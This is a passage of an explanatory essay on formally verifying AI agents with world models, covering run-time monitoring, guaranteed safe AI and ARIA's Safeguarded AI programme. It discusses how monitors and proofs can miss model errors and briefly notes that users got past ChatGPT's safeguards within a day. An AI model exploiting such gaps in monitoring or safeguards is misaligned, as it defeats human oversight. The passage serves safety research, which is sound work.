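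Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 21%, and the highest compression precision of any model was 53%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

A model that fails the compression test is also hard to use in a search for reachable states. If it treats two histories differently even though they lead to the same state, the auditor has to follow each one separately, and the search loses its advantage over trying every run.

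These tests compare the model with the true automaton, so an auditor can't run them on a world whose rules nobody knows. If the automaton is available, checking the policy against it directly is better. The tests are more useful for deciding whether to trust a learning method.

### Models that come with their own error estimate

Some researchers learn a simplified model together with a measure of how far it differs from the environment. Delgrange describes work based on *bisimulation metrics*, which limit the differences between two systems' transition probabilities and rewards. In principle, this limit could serve as the ε in the error formula. But he notes that current estimates often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. These assumptions fail when the policy changes, as with the robot that discovers a shortcut.

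Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates while the agent runs and marking poorly known regions as uncertified. His paper is a research agenda without experiments. A related method, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

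An auditor could apply the same idea to a finished check. For each action a, let C_a be the set of states in which the developer has tried that action often enough. The set

R ∧ π_a ∧ (not C_a)

contains the reachable states in which the policy chooses a without enough data behind it. If all of these sets are empty, the proof never relies on guesses about untried actions. It may still rely on too few trials, as with the 300 closings.

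### Exact programs with the wrong rules

A program doesn't drift as a step-by-step predictor does. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small worlds with hand-written reference rules. Programs that passed their checks matched the reference on all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each next state separately completed none of them correctly. With only 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the programs' success rate extends down to 86%. The software's developers also ran the test themselves, and all three worlds have rules that are easy to state.

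Schwoebel and colleagues call a program "verified" if their software confirms that it has the right format and keeps certain declared conditions true on a set of test cases. A second language model can also review the program. The researchers acknowledge that passing these checks does not show that the rules are correct. When a small language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch.

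For the laboratory robot, a developer might declare the condition "closing the door never changes whether the robot holds a vial". A program in which closing the door changes only d would satisfy it, and so would a program that includes the accident. An auditor could use a model checker to prove such conditions for all reachable states instead of testing a few cases, but the proof would apply only to the program.

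### Proofs about neural dynamics

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes a way to train a policy for a continuous system so that a verifier can prove the policy safe for a fixed number of steps. Both the policy and the world model are neural networks. For each step, the verifier calculates a region that contains every state the system could be in, then checks that this region avoids the unsafe states. Training starts with short runs and gradually extends them. If one policy can't cover all starting states, the method trains others for the rest.

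In tests on two driving tasks and three drone tasks, the method proved safety for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods. However, the proofs assume that the network exactly describes the true dynamics, so they do not account for differences between the network and a real drone.

An auditor can allow for this difference by enlarging the region by a distance δ after each step. The enlarged region satisfies the soundness condition if the real state is always within δ of the prediction. Suppose each stride of the walking robot can be off by up to 0.1 metres. After one step the foot lands between 1.4 and 2.1 metres, so it may touch the wet patch, and the alarm is now justified. As with ε, the developer needs a good argument for δ, and an average error is not enough because δ must cover the largest error.

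Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, represent uncertainty inside the model by using a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights and so gives a range of predictions where the data are inconclusive. Their program divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the last step, calculating for each cell a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe state. On their hardest task, policies designed to maximise this bound had more than four times as many certifiable states as policies trained only on data. The method does not yet scale to the environments that leading reinforcement learning systems use.

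Wicker and colleagues point out that their results hold only for the distribution the network learned. Their model also draws new weights at every step, which can understate the risk from a constant error. Suppose a steady wind pushes a drone one centimetre per step, either left or right, and the data don't show which. A wall stands 50 centimetres to the right. Over 100 steps the wind pushes the drone a metre, so the drone has a 50% chance of hitting the wall. If the model draws the wind's direction again at each step, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the calculated risk is less than one in a million. An auditor should therefore check whether a model draws an unknown constant once per run or again at every step.

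### Comparing the model with events

An agent can keep testing its world model while it operates. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists such *run-time monitoring* as an additional layer of defence. The monitor checks whether new observations are consistent with the model and reports anomalies that may matter for safety.

Decision diagrams make this check very fast. After each action, the monitor looks up the pair (previous state, current state) in the transition relation, which takes at most 200 tests if each state has 100 variables. If the pair is missing, the model excludes the transition that just occurred, and the proof no longer covers the rest of the run.

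For the laboratory robot, the monitor would detect the step from 111 to 011 only after the robot was already outside with the vial. Monitoring can prevent harm only if the model fails visibly before the harm occurs. A model that also recorded contact between the door and the robot might give the robot time to stop the door. The monitor also needs accurate sensors and, for learned features, a reliable translation from images into bits.

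### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of verification to AI systems far more capable than a laboratory robot. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that supplies a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for systems that could do great damage. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

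They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
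| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Wu and colleagues' neural dynamics would be level 1. A program written by a language model could reach level 2 or 3, and perhaps 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. Level 4 would be extremely hard to compute for most systems. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

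People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the behaviours a person might show, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the agent to be safe under all of them. The laboratory robot's model would then include the person who can bump it out of the lab, so the laboratory would have to add a barrier or change the task before the robot could pass verification. But if a model allows people to do almost anything, few useful agents will pass.

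An obvious objection to the programme is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies, some more convincing than others.

A model can include its own uncertainty. If its error rate per step is at most ε, the probability of staying safe over n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound requires a trustworthy ε, and it weakens quickly over time. With an error rate of one in a million per step and one step per second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls below 92% within a day.

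Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The taxi experiment is some evidence against this inference, because the transformers found shortest routes without a coherent map. Their skill was fragile, though, so they are not a clear counterexample. An accurate model might also be impossible for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

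Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems largely right. The assumption "Closing the door changes only the door" is false in the example, but an engineer who reads it can question it. It would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

Delgrange considers it brittle to train a policy first and verify it afterwards, because environments and goals keep changing. He would instead make the verifier part of the learning process. This could keep the guarantees up to date, but an outside auditor would then have to examine a policy, a model and a proof that all change while the agent is in use.

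The best-known attempt to put the proposal into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would no longer fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

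Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the revised plan in May 2026. ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. It is due to end in late 2027.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA chose this field because the need is urgent and results come quickly. The soundness condition is also easier to meet there, since much of the "world" is software whose rules are already written down. Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs. People would then have to concentrate on auditing the specifications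 and the assumptions behind them.
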